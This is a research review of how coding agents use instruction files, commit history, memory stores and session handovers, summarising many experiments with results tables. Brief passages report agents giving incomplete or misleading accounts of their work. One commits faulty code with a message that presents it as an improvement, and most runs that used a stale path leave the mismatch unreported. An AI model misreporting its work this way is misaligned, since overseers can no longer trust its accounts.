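Until someone tests this, a project can avoid the uncertainty by keeping lasting decisions in the instruction file and progress in the notes. CLAUDE.md could also import the notes, so that the agent receives them the same way as the instructions, but outdated notes would then have the same priority as outdated instructions.

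### One sentence that reverses the result

Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's file instructing the agent to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency in the final reply. The table shows the sentence's effect on each agent, with 80 runs per condition.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
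| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Overall, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. A user needs to add the sentence only once and doesn't have to know which files are out of date. The reports also give a team a list of lines to correct.

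However, in all 40 projects the code was current and the file was outdated. The reverse is true when a team has just adopted a new convention, as in the third stage of Zhu and colleagues, and the sentence would then probably lead agents back to the old convention. Writing into a rule that it takes priority might prevent this, but the agent would then have two contradictory instructions, and neither study tested that case. Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agent software could put the sentence in the system prompt for all users, which would extend the same risk to projects in the middle of a change.

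### Outdated commands and paths

A wrong convention rarely causes an error, because `print` works as well as logging. A wrong path is different, since the agent runs a command or opens a folder and finds nothing there. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from real, active projects:

- a test command in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, that named a folder the tests had left
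- a procedure for adding a component to aghub, a Rust project, that placed new code in a folder that had moved
- the location of a source file in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models

The researchers created 22 bugs in these projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them in Claude Code. They left the line outdated in some runs, corrected it in others and removed it in the rest. The code and tasks were identical across the 732 runs, and the table shows how many used the old path.

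| Instruction | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every run used the outdated command. No cog task required the file named in cog's outdated line, and no run looked for it there, although the line was always in the context window.

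The aghub results depended on how specific the bug report was. When the report described only the general area of the problem, the agents searched the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and the correct module, Haiku still searched the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. An outdated line therefore matters mainly when the task leads the agent to it, and more so when the agent has no other starting point.

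The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the instruction file contained. The only detectable increase in tool calls was for Sonnet, which used 7.8 per run when the test command was wrong and 5.8 when it was correct. Removing the command didn't reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then needed extra ones to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the code's structure even after the researchers had deleted the line naming it, so correcting a line worked better than deleting it.

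The outdated test command also failed in a misleading way. The agents piped its output through a program such as `tail`, which prints only the last lines, so the shell reported whether that program had succeeded, not whether the tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check after the repair ran no tests. A harness that begins each session with a basic test could have the same problem, and the agent might build on broken code because the check appeared to succeed.

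No agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 found the right one, usually within a few calls, but only 21 mentioned the mismatch in their final reply. The agents were asked to fix a bug, not to maintain documentation, so these results show only their default behaviour. In a project with fresh sessions, each new session can try the old path again because the earlier agent left no record of the correct one.

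### How often instruction files go out of date

The three lines had stayed in their files through 2, 13 and 4 later edits, so even a regularly updated file can keep a wrong line. Many files receive few updates. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had not changed since they were first committed. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined files from 1,000 public repositories and found that 40.4% of the files it analysed had only one recorded modification.

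An instruction file that nobody has changed may still be correct. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) looked for mismatches between instruction files and code. In 23.0% of 356 repositories, its checker flagged references in instruction files to code that may no longer exist, according to Mehtiyev and colleagues. The checker looks for missing names, so it would miss an outdated convention such as the `print` rule. Some flagged references may also be harmless.

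Written instructions can disagree with the code even in well-maintained projects. Xu and Wu found that after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a guidance file in its repository still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, AGENTS.md in Codex's own repository instructed agents to update a document that no longer existed.

Written instructions can also contradict each other. In a sample studied by Shanto and colleagues, 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files had them in more than one format, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections they compared, 16.1% gave different guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md specifies one program for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md specifies another. If sessions of Codex and Claude Code took turns on such a project,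 each could follow its own file correctly and undo the other's formatting.

### Do instruction files help agents complete tasks?

Agents follow these files closely, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files also improve their work. The study ran four models (Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder) on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no instruction files, and on a new benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Agents worked without a file, with a model-generated file or, on the new benchmark, with the developers' file.

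| Tasks | Instruction file | Average change in success | p-value | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5% | 0.87 | 20% on average |
| New benchmark | Generated | −2% | 0.37 | 23% on average |
| New benchmark | Written by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | At most 19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The agents did act on the files. They used the Python package tool `uv` about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which accounts for much of the added cost.

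Many instruction files contain an overview of the repository, but these overviews didn't help agents find the right code. Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without an overview, and GPT-5.1 mini took more. It sometimes searched for the instruction file and read it repeatedly, although the text was already in its context window.

Hidden tests measure whether the code works, which a convention usually doesn't affect. In the third stage of the study by Zhu and colleagues, 238 of 240 runs passed the tests whether or not they had a rule to follow, while the rule completely changed how the agents wrote the code. An instruction file can therefore help a project without raising its benchmark score. Gloaguen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that developers limit the files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the repository,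 such as unusual conventions.

Other studies are more favourable. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite one with 124 pull requests (proposed code changes), in which agents finished faster and wrote fewer tokens when the project had an AGENTS.md file. In another study they cite, agents solved more tasks after researchers repeatedly refined the file using small test bugs. The benefit probably depends on what the file contains. Gloaguen and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition, used models that companies have since replaced, and tested only Python, which the models already know well.

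### The order of influence

These results and the earlier experiments on precedent suggest that when sources conflict, a new session usually follows a written rule over nearby code, nearby code over distant code, and distant code over the model's own default.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Written rules prevailed over nearby code in three separate studies that used different models and conventions. Nearby code almost always prevailed over distant code in the web-service study.

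The last step is less certain because Zhu and colleagues never gave the agents distant code that went against their default without also giving them nearby code. In the study by Sun and colleagues, unrelated applications had only a small effect on new code, so distant code probably has a small influence. Nearby code doesn't always override the default either. In the Go project, for example, Sonnet never copied the wrapper.

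The order also depends on every source being in the context window. An explicit statement about priority can change the order, as the sentence Xu and Wu added did for the top two places.

When a session follows an outdated rule, it adds code that agrees with the rule. That code stays in the repository even if someone later corrects or deletes the rule, and the next session may copy it as a precedent. None of these studies followed a project long enough to observe this whole process, but their results do show agents following outdated rules and copying existing code.

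## What do commit history and separate memory stores add?

When an instruction file and the code disagree, the commit log shows which changed last, but the current files don't. An agent that finds a rule requiring `print` in a project whose modules use logging can look up when a developer wrote the rule and when the modules switched, then judge which is out of date. Some developers also copy parts of the history, or the conversations behind it, into a separate store that an agent can search.

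### What the log holds that the files don't

The commit log preserves the order of the work, because every commit has a date, and it keeps code that later commits removed. Suppose one session adds a cache to speed up a web page, and a later session removes it because users saw old data. The cache is gone from the current files, but the log contains both changes and, if the second session wrote a useful message, the reason for the removal.

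Git keeps only what someone committed. If a session tries an approach and deletes it before committing, the attempt never enters the log. Many projects also combine all the commits of a branch into one when they merge it, which hides the intermediate steps.

Beyond the recent commits that Claude Code loads at startup, an agent reads the log by running ordinary commands:

- `git log` lists commits and their messages, and can limit the list to one file or to messages that contain a certain word
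- `git show` prints the changes in one commit
- `git blame` gives the commit that last changed each line of a file
- `git bisect` searches for the commit that introduced a fault

Bisecting starts from an old version where a test passes and a newer one where it fails. Git restores the version halfway between them, the agent runs the test, and the result rules out half of the commits. With eight commits, three tests can find the one that caused the failure. This works only if the program runs at every version in between. If one commit adds a call to a function that the next commit defines, the test fails there for an unrelated reason.

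### Repairing faults with a reconstructed history

Agents often produce one large patch that mixes several purposes, which gives `git bisect` no intermediate commits to search. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model split such patches into small commits and write a message for each. Their tool, RucTangle, checks that the project's tests load after every commit, and reorders, regroups or merges the commits if they don't. On all 131 patches tested, it produced a history that ran at every step, with a median of eight commits. Four other splitting methods produced histories with at least one version that didn't run in 21 to 37% of cases.

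The researchers then tested whether these histories help an agent repair a fault. They collected 453 patches in which six coding agents broke tests that used to pass. A different agent received the broken code and the failing tests, either with no history or with the reconstructed commits and the commit that `git bisect` identified as the likely cause. An attempt succeeded if it fixed every failing test without breaking any others. The first two models in the table made three attempts at each of the 453 patches, and the other four made one attempt at each of 150.

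| Model | Repaired the failing tests, without and with history | Also broke nothing else, without and with history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 32.8% and 39.7% | 26.9% and 31.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 41.2% and 49.4% | 30.8% and 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 35.3% and 41.3% | 29.3% and 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 62.7% and 73.3% | 50.0% and 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.0% and 79.3% | 61.3% and 61.3% |
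| GPT-6-Luna | 70.7% and 79.3% | 50.0% and 48.7% |

Every model repaired the original failures more often with the history, but five of the six also broke other tests more often. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, the new failures cancelled the gain. Qwen3.7-Flash's 3.3-point gain is only five repairs out of 150 patches, so the results for the first two models are the most reliable.

Much of the benefit may come from the bisect result. Jiang and colleagues also gave the first two models histories from two other splitting tools, without a bisect result, and these raised the success rate by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. RucTangle's history with the bisect result raised it by 4.4 and 5.2 points. The histories also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the bisect result's effect. In a test with Nemotron, merging commits at random until half remained lowered the success rate from 34.9% to 31.8%.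 With coarser commits, bisecting narrowed the fault only to a larger change, which left the agent more code to examine.

### What an agent does with a commit message

One repair in this study depended on knowing why a line existed. While changing the XML parser in pydantic-xml, an agent had added a call that marks an element as processed, but the call also erased the element's contents before the parser had read them. In one attempt without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others because the parser now reported processed elements as unexpected. In an attempt with the history, the model read the commit message explaining the call's purpose, kept the call, and moved it to run after the parser had read the contents.

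A wrong commit message can do the opposite. In poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks, an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to the help text, and the reconstructed commit message described those line breaks as redundant. Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but kept returning to the message and asking whether the tests were wrong. It reached its 80-step limit without changing anything. In a second attempt with the same message, it had similar doubts but restored the code, and all the tests passed.

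The model that wrote these messages hadn't made the changes, so it had to guess the reasons for them from the patch and the project's code. An agent that commits its own work has more information, but it can also describe a mistake as an improvement. The agent in the invented expenses project did this when it committed faulty storage with the message "Save expenses".

Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents may not use a history effectively even when they have one. They suggest training agents on both helpful and misleading histories, so that the agents learn to check explanations against the code and tests. They also recommend that any record of earlier sessions keep explanations separate from edits and test results, so that a later agent can tell what happened from what someone claimed.

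### Lore: messages that record the decision

An ordinary commit message summarizes the change, which an agent could also learn from the change itself. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes using the message for what the change leaves out. Lore relies on an existing Git feature, trailers, which are lines at the end of a message in the form of a name and a value. If session 2 of the expenses project had stored the data properly, its commit under Lore might read:

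```
Keep expenses in a database file so they survive a restart

Constraint: The server restarts every night
Rejected: One text file per expense | slow to add up
Directive: Do not go back to keeping expenses in memory
Tested: Add an expense, restart, list it
Not-tested: Two users saving at the same time
```

Before changing a file, a later agent would run a command that collects the trailers from every commit that changed that file. The `Rejected` lines should keep the agent from repeating failed approaches. The `Not-tested` lines might help even when the earlier work is wrong. A session that had to list what it hadn't tested might have written "restarting the server", and the next session would have known to check that.

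Stetsenko argues that this record can't drift from the code as a separate document can, because Git stores the message and the change together permanently. However, a recorded constraint can stop being true. If the server no longer restarts every night, the old line remains in the history, and a later commit can only contradict it. Stetsenko plans a command that lists constraints that may be outdated. He also concedes that people may approve poor entries without reading them.

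Nobody has tested whether Lore helps. Stetsenko proposes having two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with conventional commit messages, and counting how often agents propose an approach that the project has already rejected. The closest evidence is KC and Budathoki's takeover experiment, in which structured notes with similar fields reduced successors' work. Those notes were already in the prompt, whereas a Lore agent would have to run the command itself.

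### How a memory store works

A memory store is a collection of records outside the code, with a program that searches it. Ding and colleagues divide a record's life into stages. An agent observes something, writes it down, and then validates, organizes, retrieves and acts on the record. Later, the agent updates, forgets, audits or reverses it. They found that research focuses more on collecting and retrieving records than on correcting or removing them.

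Four recent systems apply this to code. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepoMem, which helps an agent find the files that need changing. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemCoder, which turns old commits into worked examples for new repairs. *CommitDistill* (Chukkapalli, Avula and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of the same name that extracts single useful sentences from commit messages. Rekal records the conversations that led to each commit, and its developer, Guo (2026), makes the case for it in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*.

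| | RepoMem | MemCoder | CommitDistill | Rekal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | The last 7,000 commits with linked issue reports, and summaries of the 200 most edited files | Past commits, each with keywords, the problem, its cause and the solution | Sentences that match patterns such as "must" or "fixed by" | Conversation turns, tool names, file paths and the resulting commit |
| When it writes | Before the task | Before the task, and again when a person approves a solution | After a merge | At each commit |
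| How an agent finds an entry | Keyword search | Search by similar meaning, then a second model ranks the results | Keyword search, with no answer below a minimum score | Combined keyword and meaning search |
| What checks an entry | The project accepted the commit | The same, or a person's approval | Fixed filters, and people can review the file | Code review, tests and merge, before others can see it |

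In MemCoder, a model reads each old commit and records its keywords, problem, cause and solution. The agent later describes its current problem, and the system returns the most similar past problems. CommitDistill uses no model, so the same history always produces the same store. It keeps its records in a plain file in the repository, where developers can review changes to them as they would any code change.

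### Measured effects on finding and repairing faults

Wang and colleagues added RepoMem to an existing agent that uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For each task, the agent named up to five files, and its answer counted as correct only if it included every file that the real repair changed. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.5%. With the commit search alone, accuracy was 74.3%, and with the file summaries alone, it was 72.8%. On 130 newer tasks from 62 projects, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.2%, a gain of four tasks.

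Commit history can help an agent find the code behind a bug. In one example from the web framework Django, a script that Django had generated to update a database lacked an import line. The original agent followed the code through several files, stopped too early and named the wrong ones. Searching the commit messages for "migration" and "import" returns several earlier repairs to the same system. Keyword search worked better than search by meaning on the Django tasks, at 79.7% against 73.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because names such as `MigrationWriter` and `OperationWriter` look similar in meaning but refer to quite different code.

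Finding the right file is only the first step of a repair. Deng and colleagues measured whole repairs on the same 500 tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and letting the agent search only records older than the issue. Besides the store, MemCoder has a second agent that uses the history to write tests and a checklist while the first agent works. The researchers removed these parts one at a time.

| Setup | Tasks solved, out of 500 |
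|---|---|
| No history and no second agent | 342 (68.4%) |
| Second agent without commit search | 358 (71.6%) |
| Raw commits | 365 (73.0%) |
| Structured commits | 382 (76.4%) |
| Structured commits and second agent | 389 (77.8%) |

Raw commits added 23 solved tasks, and rewriting them in a fixed format added another 17. The commit log is therefore useful even in its original form, although most of its messages were presumably written for people. The last gain, of seven tasks, is small enough to be due to chance, since Deng and colleagues report only one result for each setup.

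These figures don't measure the feature that matters most for a long project. MemCoder is designed to grow by storing solutions that a person has approved, but the comparison used only the existing commits of established open-source projects. An agent's project may instead have a few dozen commits, all by sessions of the same model, with messages that mostly restate the code change.

### A small retrieval test and a larger one

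CommitDistill is designed for agents that can spare little room in their context windows. Chukkapalli and colleagues wrote 12 questions about project facts and let each search method return at most 256 characters. CommitDistill returned the answer to nine questions, compared with four for BM25, a standard keyword ranking method, and one for Git's own search.

This test favours CommitDistill because the researchers wrote the questions themselves and chose ones whose answers the store already held as separate sentences. They say Git's search did poorly because it covered only subject lines, but `git log --grep` searches whole messages, so their setup may have handicapped it. The sentences CommitDistill extracts also vary in quality. Two of the researchers labelled 40 of them and judged 21 useful, and most of the rest were fragments that made no sense alone. The number of sentences also varies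 widely between projects. CommitDistill extracted 186 per thousand commits from Redis, a database whose developers write long messages, but only six per thousand from the testing framework JUnit 5.

A larger test used 200 past bug fixes from two Python projects. GPT-4o mini had to guess which files and functions each fix involved, given either the fix's subject line alone or the subject line plus three search results from CommitDistill or BM25. Two models scored the answers from 0 to 2.

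| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Subject line only | 0.703 |
| Also CommitDistill results | 0.718 |
| Also BM25 results | 0.733 |

Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The CommitDistill results in the table come from a repaired design, because the first version found nothing for about 98% of the fixes. When no pattern matches, the repaired version stores the commit's subject and first sentence, which makes it much more like an ordinary log search.

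With search results, the model scored 0.12 to 0.16 points higher on the 102 fixes where it had scored worst without them, and 0.23 to 0.27 points lower on the 15 where it had scored best. Some of both effects would appear even if the search results had no influence, because the researchers sorted the fixes by the same scores they compared against, and unusually low or high scores tend to be followed by more typical ones. The results are also consistent with extra context helping on hard problems and distracting from easy ones.

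### When retrieved history makes an answer worse

RepoMem lowered accuracy in projects with short histories. On 46 tasks from projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, the agent found the right files in 31 cases without memory and 25 with it. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to searches that returned little relevant material and distracted the agent. They also see a clear relation between history length and benefit, but the results from the seven larger projects don't support this. Pytest, which had the shortest history of the seven, gained the most (three of 18 tasks), while Astropy gained nothing with more than twice as many commits. The results show a difference only between short histories and the rest, and the drop in short histories was only six tasks.

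Memory also raised the average cost per task, from $0.58 to $0.68 on tasks the agent solved both with and without memory, and from $0.59 to $0.87 on tasks it failed both times. The extra searching often did not help the agent solve the task.

Returning more results doesn't solve this. When Deng and colleagues limited MemCoder to one search per task on a sample of 200 tasks, the gains became small beyond eight results, and a much longer list lowered the success rate. A store therefore needs a way to return nothing, which CommitDistill does with its minimum score. On six further questions, it gave a relevant answer to three and no answer to the others. BM25 found something at least partly relevant for most of the six, so in this small sample, returning nothing lost more answers than it prevented errors.

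Guo tested the same problem with recorded agent conversations. The agent first received a map of the project that briefly described its parts and how they connect. A separate model then scored whether the material was enough to answer 12 real questions from developers, giving 1 for sufficient and 0.5 for partly sufficient. The map alone averaged 0.63. Adding extracts from past sessions to every answer lowered the average to 0.29. Using a filter that added an extract only when search confidence was high gave an average of 0.50. The filter let through one extract in 12, so it helped mainly by excluding the memory.

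In Guo's solution, the agent looks in the current files to learn how the code works now, because an old conversation about how it used to work could mislead it. It looks in the recorded conversations for past intentions. Ding and colleagues warn more generally that an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because it matches the search better.

### Git as the memory

Guo argues that Git already solves problems that other memory systems handle with extra mechanisms. When a developer or agent commits, the memory system Rekal removes secrets from the conversation and stores it with a link to the commit. The link shows which session produced which change, so nobody has to label the records. Rekal can rebuild its search index and project map from the repository whenever the code changes. It shares a conversation with the rest of the team only after the project has merged the commit, so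 an agent cannot approve its own memories.

Merging is a stronger check than a model's opinion of its own notes, but it only checks the code. A reviewer may accept a working change without reading the conversation behind it, which could include a wrong explanation. Requiring a merge also filters out some of the most useful records. If a team abandons a whole branch, its commits never reach the main version, and the conversations about why it failed stay on one person's machine. Conversations that led to a merged change are kept, including any alternatives rejected along the way.

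To answer questions about why a team made a decision, Guo has the agent collect relevant turns from many sessions and write one explanation from them. In a production system of about 50,000 lines, this method averaged 0.83 over 15 questions, compared with 0.07 for a simple search for the best-matching sessions. Judging by the scores, however, only three of the 15 questions asked for reasons. On those three, the collected explanations averaged 0.50, while the project map, which isn't meant to record reasons, scored 1.00. Guo calls the results directional because there was one judge and he used his own projects. He also developed Rekal. The scores measure whether the material could answer a question, not whether an agent then completed a task.

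According to Guo, most remaining failures came from reasoning that the agent never put into words, so no search could find it. Rekal's design leaves a second gap because it saves a conversation when the agent commits. A session that diagnoses a bug and then crashes before its first commit would probably leave nothing in the store.

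## Is it better to start a new session or continue the old conversation?

Notes, commit messages and memory stores help a session that has lost its earlier conversation, but a harness can also avoid the loss by resuming the old session. Resuming may save work, since a successor given only the files took about twice as many steps as one that also had a record of the earlier work. But a long conversation can hold an agent back. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to give the same code to both a fresh session and the original one.

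### One codebase, two ways to continue

Lyu and colleagues made this comparison on three hard ProgramBench tasks. The tasks were to rebuild delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which shrinks style sheets for web pages; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. At first a single agent worked on the task, and whenever it tried to stop, the harness prompted it to continue. After 8 to 12 hours its score was rising only slowly, and the researchers continued from its code in two ways.

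In one condition, the agent resumed its session, and Codex automatically compacted the conversation whenever it grew too long. In the other, a series of fresh sessions took over. Each started with an empty conversation and worked for three hours on whatever the previous one had left in the folder, including its notes. The researchers ran both conditions with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave six comparisons.

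The chain was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if neither method had an advantage. With GPT-5.6 Sol, though, the lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. By the end, the chain was clearly ahead only on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two methods had similar scores in the other five comparisons.

The table shows how many hidden tests each GPT-5.6 Sol chain passed. The researchers ran two chains per task, each with four sessions.

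| Task | Hidden tests | At handover | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta, chain 1 | 949 | 709 | 719 | 721 | 728 | 734 |
| delta, chain 2 | 949 | 709 | 719 | 731 | 739 | 752 |
| lightningcss, chain 1 | 2,828 | 2,140 | 2,186 | 2,202 | 2,253 | 2,282 |
| lightningcss, chain 2 | 2,828 | 2,140 | 2,238 | 2,267 | 2,294 | 2,307 |
| solar, chain 1 | 1,978 | 1,314 | 1,317 | 1,359 | 1,362 | 1,407 |
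| solar, chain 2 | 1,978 | 1,314 | 1,298 | 1,375 | 1,417 | 1,424 |

The chains were still improving slowly in their fourth session. Over 12 hours they gained 2.6 and 4.5 points on delta and 5.0 and 5.9 on lightningcss. The original session, when left running, gained 0.4 points on delta and 1.5 on lightningcss in about eight hours. These figures favour the chains, but two runs of the same setup can differ by 3 to 8 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

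### Why the delta result stood out

In this case, the resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting while the fresh sessions tested a wider range of options. The code passed 81.8% of the hidden tests at the handover, and the resumed session gained almost nothing in the following 12 hours. Once each approach had cost $153 in total, the two chains of fresh sessions passed 91.7% and 89.3% of the tests, and the resumed session passed 82.5%.

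Both approaches had the same code and the same instruction to keep comparing the program with the original on new inputs. A plausible explanation is that the resumed session was working from too narrow a view of what remained to be done. A fresh session had to work out what remained, so it looked at the whole program again. This takes time, but here it also exposed work that the old session had overlooked.

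In a long session, an agent can also keep reusing its own checks. About 92 minutes into its original delta session, GPT-5.6 Sol first tested how the program displays merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines and Git can't combine the changes. Most of its later checks used example files with only one ordinary conflict. The resulting program passed 5 of the 20 hidden tests for merge conflicts, while a version written with the help of subagents passed 18.

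Something similar happened on solar, where an agent's own one-line tests had missed its faulty check for line breaks. Four fresh sessions, two of them using subagents, then took over the code. All four wrote longer test programs, ran into the faulty check within 4 to 38 minutes, and corrected it. Between 58 and 77% of the tests they gained had been failing because of this check and another faulty one. The original agent had stopped working by then, so this case can't show whether a resumed session would have found the fault too.

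Starting a new session helped little when there were fewer problems to find. The researchers also tested a delta program that already passed 868 of the 949 tests. After three more hours, two fresh single-agent sessions passed 869 and 868 tests.

Clearing the conversation also leaves the code as it was. With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, every single-agent run, resumed or fresh, finished 5.5 to 8.7 points below a program that an agent with subagents had built from the start for the same cost. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, which each later session inherited. Lyu and colleagues suspect that this structure limited the chains' scores, but they didn't test this by having a session reorganize the code first.

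### How far the chain experiment reaches

Each method had only one or two runs per task and model. The researchers chose the tasks instead of drawing them at random. They picked delta because it was the task where a single agent had scored lowest and subagents had helped most, and they expect larger effects on it than on a typical task. All six comparisons ran in Codex, and a smaller replication on Claude Code did not include fresh sessions.

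The timing of the handover matters too. The researchers switched sessions when progress had already slowed, which is when the old conversation was least likely to be useful. A session halfway through a productive change might do much better if it continues, but the experiment didn't test that case.

ProgramBench also makes it easier for a fresh session to catch up, because the agent can see within minutes where its program differs from the original. Most projects have no original to compare with.

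Even with that help, the new session destroyed its only copy of the original program in 4 of 11 handovers. ProgramBench has the agent build its program at the same path as the original, so the first build overwrites the original unless the agent has made a copy. The old sessions had saved copies outside the project folder, but the handover didn't include them. The researchers repeated those runs with the copy restored. In an ordinary project, such a loss might go unnoticed.

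Lyu and colleagues don't know why a fresh context helps. They compare it to a random restart that improves a search stuck on a poor solution. They predict that clearing the context when the score stops rising should help on other long tasks, but a harness outside a benchmark has no access to a hidden score. It would need another sign that progress has stalled, such as several hours with no increase in the number of the project's own tests that pass.

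### When a model hurries to finish

The chain experiment provides no evidence about early stopping, because the harness sent every session back to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up near its context limit, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety", and this was one reason Anthropic added context resets to its harness.

Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became "dead weight". Anthropic gives no figures for how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how much the resets helped. One reason for resetting disappeared with the new model, but the account doesn't show that Opus 4.5 works as well in one long conversation as in several short ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model from another company, still got stuck on delta in a resumed session. An agent can also stop early when its context window has plenty of room, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on atlas.

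Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for long-running agents, partly avoids the choice between keeping and discarding a conversation by storing every event in a log outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of this log, such as the events just before a particular change, and put it back in the window. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

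Anthropic chose this design because compaction and trimming are irreversible, and it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. With the log, an agent could work in a nearly empty window and look up an old test result when it needed one. Anthropic reports figures on speed, such as a drop of about 60% in the median wait for the first piece of a response, but not on whether agents write better code when they can consult the log.

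### Forgetting in stages

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, propose a method that lies between a resumed and a fresh session. Like ordinary compaction, it shortens the conversation when it reaches a set length. But it never asks a model for a summary. A fixed set of rules decides what stays:

- The system prompt, the task and the most recent exchanges stay in full.
- Results of older tool calls stay if they have at most 500 characters, and the rest are deleted.
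- Each older tool call shrinks to its name and main arguments, such as the file it opened.
- The agent's older reasoning is cut to the first 300 characters per step.

If the agent needs a deleted result, it can see which call produced it and make the call again. The rules also delete everything that an earlier compaction kept. Leaving aside the parts that always stay, the process looks like this, where S is the context window, L is the stretch of conversation since the last compaction and C is the set of excerpts from one stretch:

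```
S(2) = C(1) + L(2)
C(2) = shorten(L(2))
S(3) = C(2) + L(3)
```

When the second stretch fills the window, the harness builds the new excerpts, C(2), from L(2) alone. C(1) disappears, so the agent no longer has a direct record of the first stretch. With ordinary compaction, the second summary would include a shortened version of the first.

Nguyen and colleagues accept this loss because they consider a partly wrong summary more harmful. They argue that when a summary is mostly right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the files. Errors then build up as each new summary draws on the last. When details are visibly missing, an agent is more likely to look them up. This fits the delta case, where the sessions without a conversation looked more widely, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

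They also claim that knowledge from deleted stretches survives indirectly. The agent could see C(1) while it wrote all of L(2), so its actions in L(2) reflect what C(1) contained, and the excerpts from those actions preserve some of that influence. Suppose an agent finds in the first stretch that a library is too slow and switches to another, which it uses throughout the second stretch. By the third, the record of the slow library is gone, including the reason for switching, but the excerpts show only calls to the new one, so the agent keeps using it.

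In tests, CliffCompaction worked on very long tasks. On KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors, some runs exceeded a million tokens while the context window never held more than 128,000. After 400 steps with Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, the programs were on average 3.58 times as fast as the standard version. Ordinary summaries gave a 3.47-fold speedup at about the same cost, and keeping only the latest exchanges gave a 2.86-fold speedup at more than twice the cost. The advantage over summaries was larger on Terminal-Bench, where GLM-5.3 Flash in Claude Code solved 76.7% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own summaries at a similar window size.

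These results show that an agent can do without a direct record of its early work, but they don't show that its behaviour preserved what it had learned. The programs it had written were still on disk, so it could have kept improving by opening its last version and testing it. Nguyen and colleagues also rely on the agent's ability to reread files when they delete the contents of written files from its context. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also delete C at some compactions, leaving only the files. If the agent did just as well, the files would be enough.

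### Choosing the moment

CliffCompaction compacts the context when it reaches a set length, even if the agent is in the middle of an investigation. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to decide for itself when to compact, for example after finding the cause of a bug and before fixing it. During training, a stronger model reviewed each step and corrected badly timed compactions, incomplete summaries, and actions that ignored the summary, such as repeating a search whose result was already recorded.

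On SWE-bench Verified, the original model solved 30.4% of tasks when it kept its whole conversation. It solved 32.2% after the training with corrections, and 39.6% after further training that rewarded only solved tasks. No conversation came close to filling the 256,000-token window, so the gain didn't come from avoiding an overflow.

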